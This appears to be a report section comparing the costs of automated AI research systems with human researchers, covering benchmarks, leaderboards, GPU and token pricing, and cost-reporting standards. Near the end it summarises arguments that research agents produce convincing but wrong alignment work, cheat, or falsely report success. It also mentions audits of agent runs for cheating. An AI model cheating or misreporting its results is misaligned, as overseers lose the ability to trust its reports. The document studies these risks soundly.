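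Standards can differ as much between human reviewers as between people and software. For example, the workshop that accepted one of the AI Scientist's three papers had a lower standard than the main conference. A laboratory looking for ideas to follow up might accept a paper that has passed only a quick reading, but if it plans to build on the result, it needs to know the cost per finding that replicates. Only CodeScientist's developers come close to measuring this.

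Spending more on each attempt may not improve the odds of a usable result. Zhang and colleagues used Codex to rerun the eight topics that needed a GPU, replacing an RTX A6000 with faster H100 hardware. The average score from reviewers who could see the files fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the researchers concluded that the papers were limited by experimental design rather than computing power. The paper lists one H100 in one place and eight in another. At $2.74 per GPU-hour and Codex's average of 6.8 hours per paper, one would add $19 and eight would add $149 to a paper that had cost $8.55.

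More GPUs did help DeepScientist, which used them to run more attempts rather than to speed up each one. In a one-week test, the system had no successes with one or two GPUs, one success with four GPUs, four with eight and 11 with 16. The GPU-hours per success fell from 672 with four GPUs to 244 with 16. Weng and colleagues think this happened because the parallel searches shared their findings, so each could learn from the others' failures. If they are right, these attempts were not independent either, but here the dependence reduced the GPU-hours per success. Each number of GPUs was tested for only one week, so chance could explain much of the difference.

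## Can costs reported for different systems be compared?

Costs that developers report for their own systems usually can't be compared, because each team chooses its own tasks and counts different expenses. When a single team compares several systems, some of these differences disappear, but the results still depend on how that team configures each system. The AI Scientist-v2 cost $6.04 per topic in one 2026 study. In another, a single run of the same system generated text that would have cost more than $1,000 at list prices.

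### Three systems on the same 20 topics

The most direct cost comparison is in *NanoResearch*, from May 2026. Its researchers built a system of the same name that turns a topic into a paper and saves rules and project records for later runs. They tested it and four other systems on 20 machine learning topics. Of those four, they published costs only for the AI Scientist-v2 and EvoScientist, a 2026 system that also stores lessons from earlier runs. They ran NanoResearch on each topic in three successive rounds and priced all GPU time at $2 an hour.

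| System | Tokens per topic | Model fees | GPU-hours | GPU cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 750,000 | $3.75 | 1.15 | $2.29 | $6.04 |
| EvoScientist | 428,000 | $0.91 | 1.02 | $2.03 | $2.94 |
| NanoResearch, round 1 | 117,000 | $0.65 | 1.75 | $3.51 | $4.16 |
| NanoResearch, round 2 | 92,000 | $0.28 | 1.13 | $2.26 | $2.54 |
| NanoResearch, round 3 | 73,000 | $0.24 | 0.60 | $1.19 | $1.43 |

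Model fees make up 62% of the AI Scientist-v2's total but 16% of NanoResearch's in round 1, so how the systems rank by cost depends on the price of a GPU-hour. The next table recalculates the totals for a laboratory with idle GPUs and for one that pays $6.88 an hour, Amazon's on-demand price for an H100 in September 2026.

| System | GPUs free | $2.00 an hour | $6.88 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | $3.75 | $6.04 | $11.62 |
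| EvoScientist | $0.91 | $2.94 | $7.90 |
| NanoResearch, round 1 | $0.65 | $4.16 | $12.72 |
| NanoResearch, round 3 | $0.24 | $1.43 | $4.34 |

In round 1, NanoResearch is the cheapest of the three systems if GPUs are free and the most expensive if they are priced at Amazon's rate. In round 3, it is the cheapest regardless of the GPU price.

The researchers use round 3 for their headline comparison, a saving of 76% over the AI Scientist-v2 and 51% over EvoScientist. But that round was the third attempt at the same topic, and a user would also have to pay for the first two, for a total of $8.13. On a first attempt, NanoResearch cost 31% less than the AI Scientist-v2 and 41% more than EvoScientist. Some of what it learns should carry over to new topics, such as how to fix common bugs, but the test repeated the same topics and so didn't measure how much cheaper a new topic would be. EvoScientist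 can also learn from earlier runs, but the comparison gives only one figure for it.

NanoResearch also needs feedback from its user after each stage. In the test, Claude gave this feedback in place of a human user, and the system retrained its 8-billion-parameter planning model on it. The cost table has no separate entry for Claude's feedback or for the retraining. A real user would have to spend time giving the feedback.

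### How the other systems were set up

Most of the cost gap between the AI Scientist-v2 and EvoScientist comes from token prices, which work out to $5.00 per million tokens for the AI Scientist-v2 and $2.14 for EvoScientist. At EvoScientist's average price, the AI Scientist-v2 would have cost $3.89 per topic, closing about 70% of the gap. The description of the test lists models that NanoResearch uses, including DeepSeek-V3.2 for ideas and GPT-5.3-Codex for code, but not those behind the other systems. Cheaper models might therefore have affected the cost comparison as much as better design.

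The AI Scientist-v2 also seems to have done much less work than its developers intended. It averaged 68 model calls and just under two hours per topic. *PaperOrchestra* reports that writing the paper takes 40 to 45 calls, which would leave fewer than 30 for generating ideas and for a tree search of up to 57 branches. Either the search was much smaller in this test, or runs that stopped early lowered the average. The $6.04 is therefore a poor estimate of what the system cost when its developers ran it. Second-hand accounts put that cost at $20–25 in model fees alone.

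Many runs stopped early. The AI Scientist-v2 finished a paper with working experiments on only half of the topics, EvoScientist on 75%, and NanoResearch on all. If the average costs include the failed runs, a finished paper cost about the same with EvoScientist ($3.93) as with NanoResearch in round 1 ($4.16), while one from The AI Scientist-v2 cost $12.08.

The finished papers weren't equally good either. A language model rated them from 1 to 10, and NanoResearch led in round 1 with 8.2 for meeting the user's requirements, compared with 6.7 for the AI Scientist-v2 and 4.8 for EvoScientist. This measure favours a system designed to follow a user's preferences, especially if the other systems received no feedback. Novelty scores were closer, at 5.0, 4.0 and 4.6 respectively. Three PhD researchers also tried the systems on their own projects and gave NanoResearch 7.0 for writing in round 1,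 while no other system scored above 5.3. Their ratings support the ranking on quality, but they cover only three projects.

### Matching experiment time

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, equalised the time spent on experiments instead of comparing costs. They tested Station, an environment in which about six agents choose their own research directions and share their findings. They gave each system the main question from a recent conference paper, without the results, and counted how many of the paper's findings it recovered. Station recovered 62.7% on average over three questions. The AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the model, and OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent delegates work to others, recovered 15.4%.

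Station's experiments had run for an average of about 44, 18 and 64 hours on the three questions. Du and Chung kept enlarging the AI Scientist-v2's tree search until its experiments had run for at least as long, and instructed Codex to continue until its experiments had too. A poor result therefore cannot be explained by a system having too little time to experiment.

The rule doesn't equalise cost, because it sets a minimum number of hours but no maximum. One Codex run used 300 hours on the question that required at least 44. The hours are also elapsed time, so an hour on eight processors counts the same as an hour on one. Token use varied even more. On the 64-hour question, about how neural networks remember past inputs, Codex produced about 2 million output tokens per run, Station 6.5 to 7.7 million, and The AI Scientist-v2 with Claude Opus 4.8 43 to 61 million. At Opus 4.8's list price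 of $25 per million output tokens, The AI Scientist-v2's output alone would cost about $1,080 to $1,520.

Some of the results still allow a comparison of efficiency. After a third of its run, Station had recovered 61.2% of the findings. By then it had used less experiment time and fewer output tokens than the AI Scientist-v2 did with any model on any of the three questions. If one system uses less of both and finds more, the relative price of tokens and GPUs doesn't affect which is more efficient. Input tokens, which the comparison leaves out, and differences in model prices could still reverse the cost ranking. Du and Chung also point out that the systems used different models and workflows, so the result compares whole systems and can't show which part of Station's design helped.

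### Capping the budget

A third approach is to compare what agents achieve under the same spending limit. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is a benchmark built from five prize-winning or highly rated papers published in 2025. It removes each paper's new method but keeps its data, scoring code and older methods, and agents must invent something better. The main agent, running GPT-5, could spend up to $10 on model fees and 12 hours on one A100. Claude Code and Codex had $20 and 24 hours, so the limits still differed between systems.

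An agent may spend less than its spending limit. The GPT-5 agent spent an average of $4.31 on the main part of each task, from $1.62 on one task to $9.66 on another. The researchers think long training runs probably used up the agent's time before it could spend the rest of its budget. The agent beat the older methods in one of 15 runs. Giving the best run on each task another $10 and 12 hours didn't help, so the time and spending limits probably weren't what held the agent back.

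A limit is also of little use if a system doesn't suit the task. The AI Scientist-v2 failed to score on most of the tasks, which Garikaparthi and colleagues attribute to its instructions to generate artificial data when the benchmark required existing datasets. Dividing its spending by its successes would measure that mismatch more than the cost of its research.

The researchers estimate that running the whole benchmark costs over $300 in API fees and about $360 in GPU time. They don't show how they reached these totals, and the $360 could come from either of two calculations. Fifteen 24-hour runs would use 360 GPU-hours, which cost $360 at $1 an hour, and the API fees would be $300 if every run reached the $20 limit. Fifteen 12-hour runs would use 180 GPU-hours, which cost $360 at $2 an hour, but the API fees would be at most $150. The first calculation fits both totals better, but it implies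 a GPU price half that in *NanoResearch*.

| Study | What it holds fixed | What it lets vary |
|---|---|---|
| *NanoResearch* | Topics and price per GPU-hour | Token prices, amount of work, completion and quality |
| Du and Chung | Research question, materials and minimum experiment time | Models, tokens, and experiment time above the minimum |
| *ResearchGym* | Task, starting code, type of GPU, and maximum fees and hours for each kind of agent | Actual spending and results |

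*NanoResearch* comes closest to measuring which system is cheaper. The other two better show which system achieves more with similar resources.

### How agent leaderboards report cost

Leaderboards that test many agents face the same problems on a larger scale. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) covers coding, web browsing, science and customer service. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report 21,730 attempts at its tasks, which cost about $40,000 in total. They found that only one of six other leaderboards and testing frameworks fully compared costs.

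HAL plots accuracy against both dollars and tokens, and it gives the date of the list prices it uses, 24 September 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 offered one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and dollars on one of eight benchmarks, but one of the best between accuracy and tokens on three. A price cut, such as OpenAI's 80% cut to o3 after its release, changes only the comparison in dollars.

Kapoor and colleagues also found a ninefold difference in cost between two agents on the same web browsing benchmark. One used GPT-5 and cost $171, and the other used Claude Sonnet 4 with a different harness and cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. They ran most agents only once per benchmark because repeats were too expensive, so an accuracy difference this small could be due to chance.

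HAL's cost figures for one coding agent wrongly price cached tokens at the full input rate. This kind of error can be large. In *ResearchGym*, a $10 limit bought about 40 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens from GPT-5, which would cost $54 at the uncached prices that HAL lists. If the cost tracker had ignored caching, the agent would have reached its limit after using less than a fifth of those tokens.

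Reported costs also use different units. The $40,000 works out to $1.84 per attempt at a task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which uses a later version of HAL's data, reports a total of about $46,000 for 242 runs, or $190 per run, but each of those runs is one agent's attempt at a whole benchmark. The paper also notes that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, lacks HAL's detail on the cost of each run.

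*ResearchGym* lists a budget of roughly $1–10 for AstaBench, a 2025 suite of research tests from the Allen Institute for AI, and $466 for PaperBench, in which agents reproduce published papers. But the $10–20 it lists for itself is the limit for a single run, not the roughly $660 for the whole benchmark. A reader would need to check whether each figure covers a single run or a whole benchmark before comparing them.

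### What a comparable figure needs

The problems in these studies suggest a minimum standard for reporting. A cost figure can be compared with others if the report states:

- The unit, such as a paper, a topic or a whole benchmark, and how many of them the total covers.
- All attempts, including failed and discarded ones. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 testing an agent before they discovered that its instructions contained examples from the test.
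- Tokens by type: fresh input, cache reads, cache writes and output.
- The exact model version for each job, the date of the run and the prices used. Kapoor and colleagues found that one provider had replaced a model with a newer version under the same name.
- The type of GPU, the GPU-hours used and the hourly rate, with idle time included if someone paid for it.
- Human hours for setting up the task, giving feedback, choosing among outputs and checking results.
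- The standard of success, how many attempts met it, and what it cost to check them. Garikaparthi and colleagues report $28.20 for an agent that audited 48 runs for cheating, or 59 cents per run, in addition to the time people spent reviewing its verdicts.

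## Are automated researchers cheaper than human ones?

On small problems that a program can score, automated researchers have matched or beaten human experts at a fraction of the cost. In an October 2026 benchmark, an average run by the best model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an average expert attempt. The advantage can disappear as the budget grows, and it doesn't carry over to open-ended research or to questions whose answers are hard for people to check.

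### Four dollars an hour against $150

In the August 2026 alignment study, Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour in model fees. They paid human researchers $150 an hour, about 37.5 times as much.

The $4 for an agent-hour leaves out processors, so a result from an agent doesn't necessarily cost 37.5 times less. Renting processors at 2026 prices brings an agent-hour to between $5 and $14, which reduces the ratio to between 11 and 30. The people needed no processors because they only wrote proposals.

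The agents and the people also spent their hours on different work. The agents wrote code, trained models and often waited for scores, while the people described a method that someone else would test. A useful comparison has to measure cost per result, because an agent that took 40 hours to do what a person did in one would cost more than the person, even at $4 an hour.

### What it cost to beat a human idea

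For their human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the study's ten alignment failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to specify a training objective and the data it needed. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then tested each idea the same way they tested the agents' methods.

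At $150 an hour, one idea cost at most $1,200, and all 30 cost at most $36,000, or about $5,100 for each of the seven failures. The per-failure figure is the better one to compare with the agents' costs, because the agents competed against the best idea for each failure, and finding it meant paying for the others too.

A team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. At $4 per agent per hour, the model fees come to 5 × 6.4 × $4 = $128. The table also includes processor costs at $2.74 per GPU-hour, the October 2026 rental rate for an H100, although the agents used H200s. All the sums are calculated from Chen and colleagues' figures.

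| Work by a team of five agents | Agent-hours | Model fees | With one GPU per agent | With two GPUs per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the best human idea, average of seven failures | 32 | $128 | $216 | $303 |
| The same, for the four failures with a valid human idea | 43 | $172 | $290 | $408 |
| A full 48-hour run | 240 | $960 | $1,618 | $2,275 |

The second row is the fairer test. For the other three failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The scoring was hard on untested proposals because a single unimproved benchmark meant a score of zero.

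A laboratory that hadn't bought the human ideas wouldn't know when its agents had outperformed them, so it might well pay for the full run, which would still cost less than half of $5,100. But the $216 to $303 in the first row would pay for only 1.4 to 2 hours of a researcher's time, so a person who could find an equally good method that quickly would be just as cheap.

The human bill leaves out the cost of implementing the 30 ideas and of paying the second expert who reviewed each proposal. The agents' bill leaves out the cost of the literature survey and of the models that monitored the agents. Neither bill includes the cost of the people who prepared the benchmarks.

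Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from their scores and the people could not. They also warn that the agents' final result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If all 150 were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. This affects the 6.4-hour figure less, because a team had tried only about 21 methods by then, for which the same calculation gives 1.9 standard deviations.

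The lack of iteration may explain much of the gap. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both, at their core, trained the model to give its own honest answer even under pressure. They differed mainly in refinements, which are easier to find by trial and error. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have produced better ideas.

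Buying human ideas for the agents to start from wasn't worth the money either. In the jailbreak experiments, the researchers did seven runs each with teams that received five different human ideas, one shared idea or none. The teams without human ideas scored highest, although the difference was within the margin of error. Five ideas would have cost up to $6,000, more than six times the maximum model fees for a team.

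In Anthropic's April study, the two researchers who set the human baseline had seven days and could iterate. If they each worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, their time cost $16,800. The agents cost $18,000 and got a much better score, even allowing for some inflation in that score, but the researchers were only tuning existing methods, not inventing new ones.

### Faster at writing weak papers

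Beel and colleagues compared working time instead of money. They estimate that a paper like those the AI Scientist wrote for them would take an undergraduate 20 to 40 hours and an experienced researcher 10 to 20. Using the system took about 3.5 hours of human work per paper, so they describe it as roughly 3 to 11 times faster than a person.

The low end of this range compares the system with a quick expert (10 ÷ 3.5) and the high end with a slow undergraduate (40 ÷ 3.5). An undergraduate did most of the work in their test, so the closest comparison is with another undergraduate, which gives 6 to 11 times. Including the five hours of installation would lower this to about 5 to 9. The human times are estimates, and nobody wrote a paper by hand to check them.

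If everyone's time cost $50 an hour, a paper from the AI Scientist would cost $181, including $6 in model fees, and a person's paper would cost $500 to $2,000. The model fees are so small that the ratio between these costs is almost the same as the ratio between the hours people spend on each paper.

These estimates assume that the person would produce equally poor work, which Beel and colleagues think an experienced researcher would be reluctant to do. They judged that such tools had "little practical value" at the time, and someone who needed a publishable paper would still have had to pay for the research.

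### Experts and models with the same computing budget

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests people and models under the same limits on eight AI development tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The person or model designs experiments, interprets the results and can learn from them, while a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs all the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 and last up to 120 hours.

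The 24 experts included people who had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt was the baseline for judging the models. Jaffe and Sherburn measured efficiency by the compute multiplier, which is the computing the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing the model needed. A multiplier of 2 means the model needed half as much computing as the expert. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

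This figure measures the computing used in experiments and excludes salaries and the tokens a model uses while thinking. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, the full 40 hours cost $100, so cutting computing by a factor of 2.3 would save about $57. If the same efficiency held for a programme of experiments costing $1 million, it would save about $565,000.

The researchers also report that an average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including model fees and GPU time. An average expert attempt cost $9,123, about 32 times as much, counting the same expenses plus a salary of $119 an hour. Most of the difference must be salary, since GPU time cost at most $100 in either case.

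This understates the saving in one respect, because $9,123 is the average cost of one expert's attempt, while Opus 5.5 was compared with the best attempt on each task. If each of the 24 experts made one attempt, the eight tasks averaged three attempts each, so finding the best one cost about $27,000 per task.

But someone has to build a task before anyone can attempt it. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that this took 30 hours per task on average, which would cost $3,570 at $119 an hour. If a laboratory built a task for a single use, the total would be $3,852 with the model and $12,693 with the expert. Using the expert would then cost 3.3 times as much as using the model, rather than 32 times as much.

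Most research problems also lack such a clear score. When the researchers hid the scoring method in versions of four tasks, the earlier Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, this drop could be due to chance. The experts didn't attempt these versions, so nobody knows how much their efficiency would have fallen.

The experts were also better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

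### The budget at which people become cheaper

TasteVal's tasks are new, so nobody had yet found the early improvements. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Participants had already worked on the problem for nearly two years and had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

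METR wanted to find each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that a further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 on model fees and GPU time, and experiments accounted for about 70–90% of spending in most runs.

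GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvement. GPT-5.5 found an improvement of about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300, while Claude Opus 4.8 found about 1.5% and had a horizon of $3,300. By METR's estimate, $10,000 of human work would have bought a 4% improvement. If an agent had spent the full $10,000 to gain 1.5%, each 1% would have cost about $6,700.

The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

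| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon for GPT-5.5 | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

The human cost may well be above $2,500. One contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over a year, on top of the direct work on 18 records. That adds about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work per record that the two contributors reported. On the other hand, the contest's maintainer thought only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's was good enough to adopt.

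The horizons are also from July 2026, and newer models would probably do better. On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.84, compared with 2.3 for Opus 5.5. METR expects a more efficient harness would make the agents' improvements cheaper without changing the horizons much, because the agents ran out of good ideas before they ran out of money.

### When errors go unnoticed

The alignment, TasteVal and NanoGPT comparisons all relied on a program that could score the work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, write in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research has no such program. They distinguish crisp tasks, where people can verify success, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear standard. They are mainly concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of honesty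 tests shows about how a more capable system would behave in use.

They argue that agents could produce convincing but wrong research on such tasks without intending to deceive. Training on human approval teaches an agent to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make errors that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Because agents produce so much work, reviewers may also have less time for each piece.

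Bowkis and colleagues don't discuss prices, but their argument has a consequence for cost. If a result costs C to produce and K to check, an error survives the check with probability e, and relying on a wrong result causes a loss L, the expected cost is:

**C + K + e × L**

Suppose an agent produces a result for $300, a person produces one for $1,200, and both results cost the same to check. The agent saves $900. If relying on a wrong result would cost $100,000, that saving disappears once the agent's work is 0.9 percentage points more likely to contain an undetected error. If it would cost $10 million, a difference of 0.009 percentage points is enough. Nobody has measured either error rate for fuzzy alignment research, so it is unclear whether agents save money there once the cost of errors is included.

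Buying more cheap automated research may not make its conclusions much more reliable. Suppose ten studies all indicate that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to coincide more often than people's, because copies of a model share the same training.

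Human research contains undetected errors too, and in most fields later work corrects them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Their case is mainly theoretical. They cite cheating and false reports of success by current models, but acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

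Chen and colleagues accept the distinction. They describe their own ten failures as comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a method works, and they warn that the results may not extend to research that is harder to judge.

The evidence that automated researchers save money is therefore strongest for improving a measurable result through small, quick experiments, when a trusted test already exists and easy improvements remain. There is no such evidence for harder work. Epoch AI's agents failed to invent a training method that matched recent human research, and expert reviewers rejected both main attempts to write an open-ended paper in Kirgis and colleagues' study, so there was no success whose cost could be compared with a researcher's salary.
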